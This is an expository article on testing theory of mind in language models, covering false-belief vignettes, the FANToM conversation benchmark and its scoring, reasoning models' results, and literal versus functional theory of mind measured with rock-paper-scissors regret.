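# Theory of mind in live dialogue and multi-agent games played by language-model agents

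## What theory of mind is, and how reading a story differs from taking part

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to others and to use those attributions, for instance to predict what someone will do next or to decide what to tell them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists have since tested at what age children acquire it. Researchers have recently given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these are vignette tests, in which the model reads a short story and answers a question about what a character knows, believes or will do. But language models now also work as agents, choosing messages or moves over many turns with other agents or people, for example in a negotiation or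 a game. In these settings, the other parties' knowledge keeps changing, partly because of what the agent itself has said.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind to different meanings of the claim. A researcher may mean only that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it also reaches them by the same computation. A still stronger claim is that this computation is a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which the model runs in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Hu and colleagues would rather study the computation, but answers and moves directly test only the claim about behaviour, and the term applies to language-model agents in that sense. These tests have no bearing on whether a model is conscious.

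### Sally, Anne and the Smarties

The standard tests concern false belief because when every character is right about the world, a child who ignores minds and just reports the facts will answer every question about beliefs correctly. Reporting the facts gives a wrong answer only when a character is mistaken.

In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The child has to answer "in the basket" despite knowing that the marble is in the box. In the Smarties task, the experimenter shows the child a crayon box, reveals that it holds sweets, and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think is in it. Psychologists call the Sally-Anne type "unexpected transfer" and the Smarties type "unexpected contents".

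Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original transfer task in 1983. In it, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a different one while he is out. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

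Psychologists have also set conditions for a valid theory of mind task, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) repeats two of them. The mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and the test-taker must not be able to reach the right answer by a process simpler than attributing mental states. Most of the argument about language models has been about those simpler processes.

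Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody else's belief. Suppose Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket, because Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is still there. Bluffing depends on second-order beliefs, because a player who bluffs has to consider what the opponent believes about the player's knowledge and intentions.

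### The dispute of 2023

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%, and suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in two of the stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate; when he wrote that Sam cannot read, the figure was 98%. He argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, since a program that answers a hundred easy multiplications and then fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few chosen failures don't establish a failure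 rate, and that a model might fail because it misunderstands transparency, not minds. In his revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task: two each for the false-belief story, three controls in which the character believes the truth, and reversed versions of all four. Under this stricter scoring, the same GPT-3.5 model fell from 90% to 20%, and GPT-4 from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-old children.

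Those failures are now old. De Haan and colleagues wrote new alterations based on Ullman's principles, because newer models may have been trained on the published ones. They found that reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, were consistently more robust to such changes. The models they tested included GPT-5 and Claude. They attributed the gain to the models reaching the right solution more reliably, and saw no sign of a new kind of reasoning about minds. More reasoning doesn't always help. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a comparison across three story and transcript benchmarks in which accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer.

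Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on unaltered tests and found that GPT-4 matched or beat the human scores on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and had trouble only in recognising faux pas. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, still want researchers to rule out associative learning before crediting the models with anything more. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that frontier models perform on a par with people across various tests, but that the claim of spontaneous emergence does not survive adversarial testing. That seems a fair reading, though it leaves open what a model does when it is one of the characters.

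### Watching and taking part

However much the models improve, a story will still have a writer, and readers expect writers to include what matters. Hu and colleagues point out that a child watching a puppet scene can choose what to attend to, whereas the presence of each sentence in a text suggests that it is relevant. If the writer adds that Sam cannot taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam will rely on the label. In a live conversation, nobody selects the details in this way for a participant who will later need to remember who heard what.

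In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) sort theory of mind tests by the subject's role. In a third-person test, the subject is an observer who reads about characters and judges their states of mind. In a second-person test, the subject deals with a partner. Their example is the director task, in which a participant follows instructions from someone who sees the scene from a different angle, and has to allow for what that person can and cannot see. They use "first-person" for tests of infants and animals that cannot answer questions, in which researchers measure how long an infant looks at an event or watch how an animal behaves around hidden food. They warn that a subject who succeeds as an observer may not succeed with a partner.

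Researchers label participation differently. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-person" for an agent that takes part in a dialogue, which Aoshima and Akiyama would call second-person. Both labels make sense, since a participant has its own viewpoint and a partner to address. But the grammar of a prompt doesn't reliably show whether the model is taking part. Gong and colleagues adapted training material to dialogue by replacing the protagonist's name in stories with "I". A story about "I" is still a finished story, and a question about it is still a static test, in which nothing the model says changes what the tester asks next.

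Gong and colleagues also write the contrast down formally. In the static case the model picks the most probable option from a fixed list $O$, given a story $S$ and a question $Q$:

$$o^* = \arg\max_{o_i \in O} P(o_i \mid S, Q)$$

In the interactive case the agent $A$ has a task $T$ and the dialogue so far, $D_{1:t}$. It first estimates its partner's mental state, $z_{t+1}$, and then draws its next utterance, $u^A_{t+1}$, from its policy $\pi_A$, the rule by which it chooses what to say:

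$$z_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{ToM}}(\cdot \mid D_{1:t}, T), \qquad u^A_{t+1} \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid D_{1:t}, T, z_{t+1})$$

The model's answers don't change the story $S$, but the dialogue $D$ grows with every turn and is partly shaped by what the agent says. If the agent misjudges its partner at turn three and speaks accordingly, it has to deal with the results at turn four.

An agent taking part in a conversation also has only its own information. The narrator of a vignette states where the marble is and who saw it move, and the reader can rely on both statements. A participant has to infer what others know from what they have said and which events they witnessed, and may itself have the false belief. Psychologists and game designers call it an information asymmetry when one party has information that another lacks. The reader of a vignette sees the asymmetry from outside, while a participant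 is on one side of it and may be the less informed party.

An agent taking part in a conversation also has to update its picture of the others as the talk proceeds. The story tests come closest to this in an analysis where Kosinski gave GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time and recorded its predictions after each. In one story, John puts the cat in the basket and Mark later moves it to the box. GPT-4 gave a probability of about 100% to John looking in the basket after the first event, and still did after the second. This is a limited form of tracking, because Kosinski reset the model after every completion, so its earlier answers were never part of its input, and its predictions had no effect on the next sentence of the story.

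An agent taking part in a dialogue or game also has to decide when to think about other people. In a test question about Sally's belief, the tester has already chosen the person and the moment. The formula above also removes the decision, because the agent estimates its partner's state before each utterance. Nothing in an ordinary language model forces that step, so an agent busy with its task can go many turns without using what it could have worked out about its partner, and no one will prompt it to.

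Finally, speaking changes the beliefs an agent has to track. When the agent mentions a fact, everyone within hearing has a chance to learn it and also learns that the agent knows it. Telling one player something in front of a second changes what the second believes about the first.

### One missed fact, measured four ways

Suppose Kailey, Omar and Ines are planning a dinner on Saturday at a restaurant by the harbour. Kailey goes out to take a phone call. While she is away, Omar discovers that the restaurant has closed for repairs, and he and Ines move the dinner to Ines's flat. Kailey comes back and the three talk about who will bring wine. A researcher could test whether a language model keeps track of what Kailey missed in at least four ways.

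The simplest test is a vignette question. The researcher condenses the episode into a few sentences, one of them stating that Kailey was out of the room when the others changed the plan, and asks where she expects the dinner to be. The right answer is the harbour. If the model also answers correctly when Kailey stays in the room, or when Ines messages her about the change, that is decent evidence that its answer depends on what Kailey had a chance to learn. The vignette can't show whether the model would have noticed her absence for itself, because the researcher selected that detail and put it next to the change of plan.

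In a transcript question, the researcher gives the model a whole conversation, perhaps sixty lines long, in which the only sign of Kailey's departure is a remark about a phone call. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, takes this form. The model has to work out who was present for each statement. The researcher can ask where Kailey thinks the dinner is, which of the three know about the flat, or whether Ines believes that Kailey knows. A run of correct answers is better evidence that the model is tracking who knows what than answers about a vignette are. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may simply have missed a detail in a long text. Hu and colleagues want testers to report and control for extra demands of this sort. The model is also still an observer, since it reads the whole conversation at once, can't confuse anyone in it, and considers Kailey's beliefs because the researcher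 asked about them.

A belief probe asks the question during play. The model now plays Omar and has a record of only what Omar has heard and said. Just after Kailey returns, the researcher interrupts and asks where she will go on Saturday. The answer shows what the agent can work out at that moment from Omar's information. Repeating the probe after every turn shows whether the answer changes once Ines says, in Kailey's hearing, that her flat is on the third floor. However, the probe directs the agent's attention to Kailey, which may improve its later play if the probe stays in its record. It is therefore cleaner to question a copy of the agent and then discard the copy. The correct answer can also be uncertain, because no narrator has stated what Kailey believes and the researcher has to reconstruct it from the information that reached her. Even a correct answer does not show that the agent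 will use it in play.

Kailey says that she will come straight from work on Saturday, and it is Omar's turn to speak. Nobody has asked about her beliefs, but the agent must choose whether to tell her that the dinner has moved or carry on about the wine. The researcher is now observing functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to a particular other agent. The probe measured literal theory of mind, the ability to predict correctly what that agent believes or will do.

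The choice is the closest of the four to what people want from an agent, but it is also the hardest to interpret on its own. An agent that habitually repeats the latest news to whoever walks in would tell Kailey the right thing without tracking what she knows. As in Kosinski's revised test, the researcher can check for this by running the scene again with Kailey in the room throughout and seeing whether the agent still tells her the news she has just heard. If the agent says nothing in the original scene, it may have missed her absence, or it may have expected Ines to tell her. Silence is the correct move if the dinner is a surprise party for Kailey, so the researcher can't score the choice without knowing the agent's goal. A probe at the same turn helps to separate these cases. If an agent wants Kailey at the dinner and correctly predicts that she will go to the harbour, but still lets her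 leave without saying anything, it has a problem that neither the vignette nor the transcript could have revealed.

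## Who knows what in a conversation: FANToM and the tests after it

FANToM (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test built on transcripts of conversations that people join and leave. It uses conversations because stories tend to reveal the answer. A writer may mention that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is. People in conversation rarely say such things, so a reader has to work them out from who was present.

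### How a character comes to miss something

Kim and colleagues used InstructGPT davinci-003 to write 256 conversations of small talk on topics such as pets and personal growth. Each begins with two or three strangers and has up to five participants at a time. When the subtopic changes, a character may say they are leaving and give one of 64 prepared reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, while the others keep talking. Kim and colleagues instructed the model not to mention details of the earlier conversation when the character returns, so the character doesn't learn what they missed.

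GPT-4 then picked out what the others had said during the absence and not repeated afterwards, and wrote factual questions about it. It answered each question twice, once using the part of the conversation that the character missed (the full answer) and once using only the part that the character heard (the limited answer). Annotators checked every conversation for coherence and verified the multiple-choice answers. Kim and colleagues removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the annotators marked as wrong. The finished benchmark has about 10,000 questions.

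In the example that they print, Kailey steps out for coffee while Linda, David and Sally go on talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The fact question is what breed the dog is. The full answer is that Linda has a golden retriever, and the limited answer is that there is no information on the breed. Kim and colleagues turn this one fact into six types of question about the people:

| Type | Question | Right answer |
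|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Any wording of "Kailey does not know" |
| Belief, multiple choice | The same question, with two options: Kailey believes it is a golden retriever, or Kailey does not know | Kailey does not know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? (then the same for each of the others) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally; no for Kailey |
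| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (then the same for each of the others) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally; no for Kailey |

The answerability questions require the model to find out the breed and then decide who knows it. The information-access questions give the breed, so the model only has to decide who knows it. A list answer earns no partial credit. The yes-or-no questions cover every character, so a set with four characters contains at least twelve answers. A program scores a free response by converting it and the two reference answers into vectors that represent their meaning, then checking which reference answer is closer to the response.

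Some sets have less clear answers. In another printed example, Gina is away when Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to be fit. Gina then comes back and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. That is a reasonable guess, but a careful reader might say that Gina doesn't know.

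### Non-merging and mentalizing

Kim and colleagues designed the questions to meet the two conditions for a valid test mentioned earlier, which the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set out in 2020: "non-merging" (the mental state differs from the test-taker's own) and "mentalizing" (no simpler process is enough to pass). If you and a friend both think the remote control is on the sofa, your correct answer about your friend's belief may only report your own belief. FANToM separates the model's knowledge from a character's by giving the model the whole conversation. The model has read that the dog is a golden retriever, but Kailey hasn't heard this, so a model that names the breed when asked what Kailey believes has merged her knowledge with its own.

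A language model could simply pick whichever answer shares the most words with the text. Kim and colleagues therefore made the wrong answers overlap with the conversation more than the right ones do. This catches word matching, but a program could still record who was present for each remark, treat those people as knowing it, and get nearly every FANToM question right without representing a belief as such.

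One second-order question asks what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. GPT-4 did slightly better on second-order questions (66.7%) than on first-order ones (63.8%), and most of the other models also scored higher on them, even though these questions seem to need an extra step of reasoning. Kim and colleagues build the options for both types from the same full and limited answers, so noticing that Kailey was absent is probably enough to answer either.

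### The scores of 2023

The main measure, the All score, is the percentage of question sets in which a model answers every question correctly, excluding free-response questions. Eleven students tried 32 sets between them and solved 28, or 87.5%. The best result from a model without special training came from GPT-4 with chain of thought, where the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers. It solved 26.6% in June 2023 but 14.8% in October, even though the version label was the same. Without chain of thought, it solved 12.3% in June and 4.1% in October. Of the thirteen models that Kim and colleagues tested, no other model without special training scored above 6.2%.

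They also trained two models on part of FANToM. Google's Flan-T5 XL, which they tested on conversations about other topics, solved 53.7% of the sets, and InstructGPT curie-001 solved none.

Models tended to credit characters with information they had missed. InstructGPT davinci-003 picked the right belief from two options only 17.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so it was consistently choosing the answer that contained what the character missed. On the list questions, models more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did. With chain of thought, models included fewer people who didn't know, but most left out more people who did.

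Longer inputs also lowered scores. The scores above are for short inputs, which contain only the part of the conversation around the absence and average 13.8 turns. With the whole conversation, which averages 24.5 turns, the score for GPT-4 with chain of thought fell from 26.6% to 15.4% in the June run, and the score for the trained Flan-T5 fell from 53.7% to 47.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra work of finding the relevant passage.

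### Was the success illusory?

Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. In the June run with chain of thought, GPT-4 chose the right belief 80.6% of the time but solved only 26.6% of the sets. They take such gaps as a sign that some of the successes were illusory, and conclude that theory of mind had "not yet emerged in any manner" in these models.

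A low All score doesn't establish this by itself, because a fairly good model can have one. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all of six answers right with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. Kailey's set has eleven answers, not counting the free response, and the model will get all of those right with probability $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$.

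The comparison with people was also uneven. The students answered only the multiple-choice belief question and the two lists, because Kim and colleagues thought the yes-or-no questions would be redundant for them. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each of three independent questions correctly would get all three right 73% of the time. The models also had to answer the yes-or-no questions, and a wrong answer to any of them would fail the whole set.

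Fixing this would not have closed the gap for GPT-4. Its score on the students' three formats could not have been higher than 51.1%, its score in the June run on the hardest of them, the answerability lists. The comparison is less certain for the trained Flan-T5, because the same reasoning only limits its score to 75.0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the human score, based on 32 sets, runs from roughly 72% to 95%.

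The best argument in FANToM is that the errors should not be independent, because all the questions come down to "who is aware of the information?" Someone who has noticed that Kailey was out makes one judgement about it rather than eleven, and will tend to get the whole set right or wrong. The published scores allow a rough check. If the answers were independent, the All score would equal the product of its parts. If they all depended on one judgement, it would be close to the lowest part.

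| | Belief choice | All answerability questions | All information-access questions | Product of the three | Actual All score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 77 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, June 2023 | 80.6 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 19 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, October 2023 | 74.7 | 31.4 | 41.1 | 10 | 14.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 28 | 53.7 |

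This check is rough because a set can contain more than one belief question, but the pattern is fairly clear. People's errors clustered, with the students' roughly eight wrong answers all falling within four sets. GPT-4 scored higher on whole sets than independent errors would predict, so its answers were somewhat related, but it scored well below its lowest score on any one part. That supports Kim and colleagues. The Flan-T5 result complicates the picture because its errors clustered even more neatly than people's did. Training on the question formats can apparently teach a model to answer consistently, even when its answers are wrong.

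Kim and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing what a model's answerability and information-access answers implied about the same character. GPT-4's best score was 73.4%, so in about a quarter of cases its answers implied both that a character knew the breed and that the same character didn't. Some of these contradictions may come from the model getting the breed wrong, since only the answerability questions require it to find the breed itself.

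"Illusory" seems a fair word for the 80.6%, which overstates how reliably GPT-4 kept track of who knew what. But the scores don't support the stronger conclusion that no ability had emerged, because an ability can be present but unreliable.

### Reasoning models on the same test

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) and *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) report All scores for newer models. Each used 64 of the short conversations and tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

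| Model | Reasoning model? | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | No | 11.1 | – |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | No | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, chain of thought | No | – | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1, chain of thought | No | – | 52.8 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.0 to 1.9 | 5.7 |
| o1 | Yes | 28.3 to 37.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 37.9 | 49.1 |
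| o3 | Yes | – | 54.7 |

The ranges cover different settings for how much the model reasons. The newest models here, GPT-4.1 and o3, date from April 2025.

Chain-of-thought prompting helps, raising GPT-4o's score from 11.1% to 40.7%. The benefit of training a model specifically to reason is less clear. de Haan and colleagues reprint the 2025 results of Kim and colleagues and identify FANToM as the benchmark where reasoning models are furthest ahead, which they attribute to greater consistency. However, their table omits the rows for ordinary models with chain of thought. GPT-4o's 40.7% with chain of thought is higher than o1's score at every setting, though lower than the 44.4% they list for an earlier version, o1-preview. Kim and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that reasoning models do not consistently outperform ordinary models using chain of thought.

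Small differences in the table mean little. The scores from Zhou and colleagues are all multiples of 1/53, which implies 53 scored items worth 1.9 points each. GPT-4.1 trails o3 by one item, and the margin of error on o3's score is about 13 points either way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11 points higher in one paper than in the other.

The All score may also partly measure whether a model follows the answer format. Kim and colleagues gave the reasoning models extra formatting instructions and report that scores were significantly lower without them. At its highest setting, o3-mini answered 99.5% of false-belief questions correctly on ParaphrasedToMi, a benchmark of short stories, but solved only 1.9% of the FANToM sets. A failure of theory of mind probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

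Individual belief questions have become easy for some systems. *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which presents a prompting method for recursive reasoning about beliefs, reports a best accuracy of 97.53% on 324 FANToM belief questions. The comparable figure for the students is their 93.8% on multiple-choice belief questions, not their All score. The paper also describes an error already seen in 2023, in which a model treats a character who arrives late and hears the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

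### Attendance or belief

Most methods that raise FANToM scores make the model write down who heard what. Kim and colleagues proposed thought-tracing, which goes through the text step by step and records what one chosen character perceives. It keeps four guesses about what that character is thinking and gives more weight to those that best explain what the character does next. Combined with chain of thought, it raised GPT-4o's score from 40.7% to 54.7%. In tests of thought-tracing without chain of thought, removing the record of perceptions lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points, while removing the weighting of guesses did not lower it.

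Zhou and colleagues had a model convert each conversation into a structured record of what every participant observes and does at each moment. Adding this record to the prompt raised the average All score of seven models from 38.5% to 49.6%. The instructions for making the record included FANToM's central rule, that people who leave can't perceive the conversation until they rejoin, so the answering models got a record that already had the rule built in.

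Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, argue from this kind of result that FANToM and two similar benchmarks mainly test parsing (reading off what happened) and state tracking (keeping the record up to date). They wrote a small set of rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for planning programs. The rules cover seven actions, such as moving, asking and telling, and include a marker for who has heard which utterance. A language model translates the conversation into these actions, a program carries out every action that the rules allow, and the language model then answers the question given the program's record.

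GPT-4o averaged 45.3% on FANToM with chain of thought alone. It averaged 74.7% with the translated actions but no program to check them, and about 80% with the full method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40.5% to 79.3%. Yi and colleagues argue that if the difficulty had been in reasoning about belief, large errors should have remained after the program did the tracking.

These percentages are averages over questions, so they can't be compared with All scores. The main results table in Yi and colleagues mixes the two, listing their own 80.0 next to the 54.7 for thought-tracing and the human 87.5. They describe the human figure as a per-question average, but it is the All score from 2023. Their baseline also looks low. They report 27.1% for GPT-4o with chain of thought on the information-access questions. In the 2025 tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o with chain of thought got every such question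 right in 71.2% of sets, which is a stricter measure. The two papers must differ in their samples, prompts or scoring, and part of the improvement from 45% to 80% may come from whatever lowered the baseline.

Even so, the main point of Yi and colleagues is plausible. Once a record shows who heard each remark, one can simply look up who knows that Linda has a golden retriever. One could conclude that FANToM fails its own mentalizing criterion, since keeping a register is simpler than reasoning about minds. One could also reply that understanding that people know what they have heard and don't know what they missed is a basic piece of theory of mind, which Yi and colleagues supplied in their rules. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because an agent that loses track of who was present during one of FANToM's short conversations, which run to about 300 words, will misjudge what people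 know.

Yi and colleagues suggest that the All score goes beyond tracking and tests something closer to belief reasoning, because it requires a consistent set of answers about one situation. They also read 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures on the other two benchmarks. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong inference from it.

### The model reads everything and says nothing

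Only the characters interact in FANToM, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "in Interactions". The model reads even the part of the conversation that Kailey missed, and its answers never reach her. Zhou and colleagues therefore class FANToM as a static, third-person test.

This has a lot to do with how Kim and colleagues meet the non-merging criterion. The model's information differs from Kailey's because the model sees everything. If it played Kailey, it would have to suspect from a few hints that the others knew something it didn't. None of the six question types puts the model in that position.

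The conversations are also tidier than real ones. Characters say when they leave and when they are back, because the prompts told the writing model to make this clear. In real conversations, people can miss just as much by looking at their phone for a minute, without telling anyone. The others also don't tell Kailey what she missed, as friends normally would, so the test seldom shows whether the model would notice that she had caught up. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations are all small talk and that the characters have no history with one another.

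Later conversation tests mostly cover new subject matter, but the model still reads the conversations rather than taking part in them. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists several of these tests. In PersuasiveToM, the model answers questions about how desires, beliefs and intentions shift during a persuasive dialogue, and then about which persuasion strategy fits them. In DialToM, the model uses the participants' states of mind to predict how a counselling, emotional support or persuasion session will develop.

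ConfAIde, a privacy benchmark from 2024, comes closer to testing action because the model, which still sees everything, has to decide what to pass on. In the part that Zhou and colleagues used, the model reads a meeting and writes a summary that must include the key details without revealing private information to outsiders. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 99.5% of 200 summaries, o3 on 91.0% and GPT-4o on 57.5%. GPT-4.1 solved barely half of the FANToM sets in the same paper, so a model can often fail under FANToM's strict scoring and still handle this simpler decision almost perfectly.

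Restricting what the model sees requires giving it a role. In SOTOPIA, a 2024 platform on which Zhou and colleagues also ran models, each of two agents has a private goal and works from the conversation so far. An evaluator rates how well the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10, but this score doesn't show whether the agent knew what its partner knew. SOTOPIA-ToM, a 2026 successor, addresses that more directly by testing how several agents manage information under explicit information asymmetry. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that interventions based on theory of mind improve how agents handle the information.

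## Predicting another agent and acting on the prediction

Once a model has a role to play, a researcher can compare what it predicts about its partner with what it then does. People who want Kailey at the dinner and realise she is about to go to a closed restaurant will normally tell her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no one should assume a language model will act on its predictions in this way. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced the terms "literal" and "functional" theory of mind and a measure for each.

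### Measuring the prediction and the play

Suppose an agent plays $T$ rounds of a game with a partner. The partner makes the moves $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and the agent predicts the moves $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T$. The literal loss is the distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}} = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1, \dots, a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ converts the moves into what the researcher wants the agent to predict, which may be the moves themselves or a goal or belief that explains them, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a distance measure. In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues leave the moves unchanged and calculate the percentage of wrong predictions.

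The functional measure is regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with the best possible response to the same partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Regret compares the reward $r_t$ that the agent earns in round $t$ with the reward $r_t^{*}$ that the best strategy would have earned. It does not measure the agent's predictions, so an agent could have no regret without ever forming an explicit view of its partner, or could lose every round despite predicting every move.

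To connect the two measures, Riemer and colleagues simulate a player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. This player knows the payoffs, so its regret, $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$, depends only on how good the predictions are. If $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$ is low and the model's own regret is high, the model predicted well enough to play well but didn't choose the best replies to its predictions.

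### A partner who always plays rock

In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner plays rock in every round, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point each time. A player who chooses the three moves equally often earns, on average,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 0$$

and so has a regret of 1.0 per round. Foreseeing every rock makes no difference if the player goes on choosing this way.

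If the opponent plays rock, a player who expected scissors will play rock, tie, and score 1 point less than paper would have scored. A player who expected paper will play scissors, lose, and score 2 points less. If both mistakes are equally common, the average loss is 1.5 points per mistake. A player who followed predictions that were right 96.8% of the time would therefore have an average regret of $0.032 \times 1.5 = 0.048$ points per round.

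Riemer and colleagues ran matches of 100 rounds in which the partner repeated one randomly chosen move. For comparison, they included a simple tabular learner, which records how well each move has done after each combination of moves in the previous round. It starts with a high estimate for every untried move and isn't given the payoffs in advance. The language models in these matches all date from 2023.

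| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama-2 70B earned about 3 of the 100 available points, roughly what a player would get by choosing at random. Mixtral earned about 46 and the tabular learner about 92. Llama-2 could have earned 95 if it had acted on its own predictions.

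Choosing evenly among the moves is also the Nash equilibrium of the game, so no opponent can exploit it, and the models' play could be defended as safe. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play makes sense when every other player also plays optimally, but most partners, human or artificial, do not. Against someone who has just played rock ninety times, choosing evenly gives up nearly all the available winnings.

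### From one game to a claim about tests

Riemer and colleagues argue from results like these that most theory of mind tests are "broken". The tests measure prediction, usually by asking a model questions about events it takes no part in. A prediction score is informative about an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on its predictions, and language models do not reliably do so. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a partner. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when a person will make the decision and only wants the model's view of someone else.

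The premise about existing tests in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is fair, and applies to tests from Sally and Anne to FANToM. The premise about using predictions also seems right, though the contrast with people is less sharp than the paper suggests. *EnactToM* itself cites a 2003 experiment in which adults with full access to a partner's perspective still fell back on their own when under load. Most of the argument depends on whether language models really fail to use what they predict, and the numbers could have several other explanations.

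### Did the player ever see the prediction?

The model may not have had its prediction available when it moved. Riemer and colleagues obtained the move and the prediction with separate prompts. For the move, they gave the model the rules and every earlier round, then asked which option it would choose. For the prediction, they gave it the same history, its own move in the current round, and an unfinished sentence about what the other player chose. After ninety sentences that end the same way, a language model can complete the next one correctly by continuing the pattern, without any view of its partner.

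The format explains part of the gap. When Riemer and colleagues posed both tasks to Mixtral as ordinary questions, its predictions were right only 59.6% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have given a regret of 0.606 per round, while Mixtral's actual regret was 0.881. The gap between the two was 0.28, compared with 0.49 in the original format.

They also tested a method they call social prompting, in which the model first predicted the partner's move and the next prompt repeated this prediction and asked for the best reply. Mixtral's predictions were now right 92.0% of the time, so following them would have lost 0.119 per round, but Mixtral lost 0.643. This gap remains even when the prediction is in the prompt, so separate prompts can't account for it.

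### Exploring, calculating or understanding the partner

Alternatively, the models may have predicted their partner well enough but been bad at something else, since regret depends on everything that goes into playing well. A player who meets a stranger has to try a few moves to find out what works, and the formula counts the resulting losses as regret because it compares the player with a strategy that is perfect from round one. The tabular learner's 0.083 gives a rough idea of how much regret this exploration must add. Regret also depends on how well the player works out the best reply from the payoffs.

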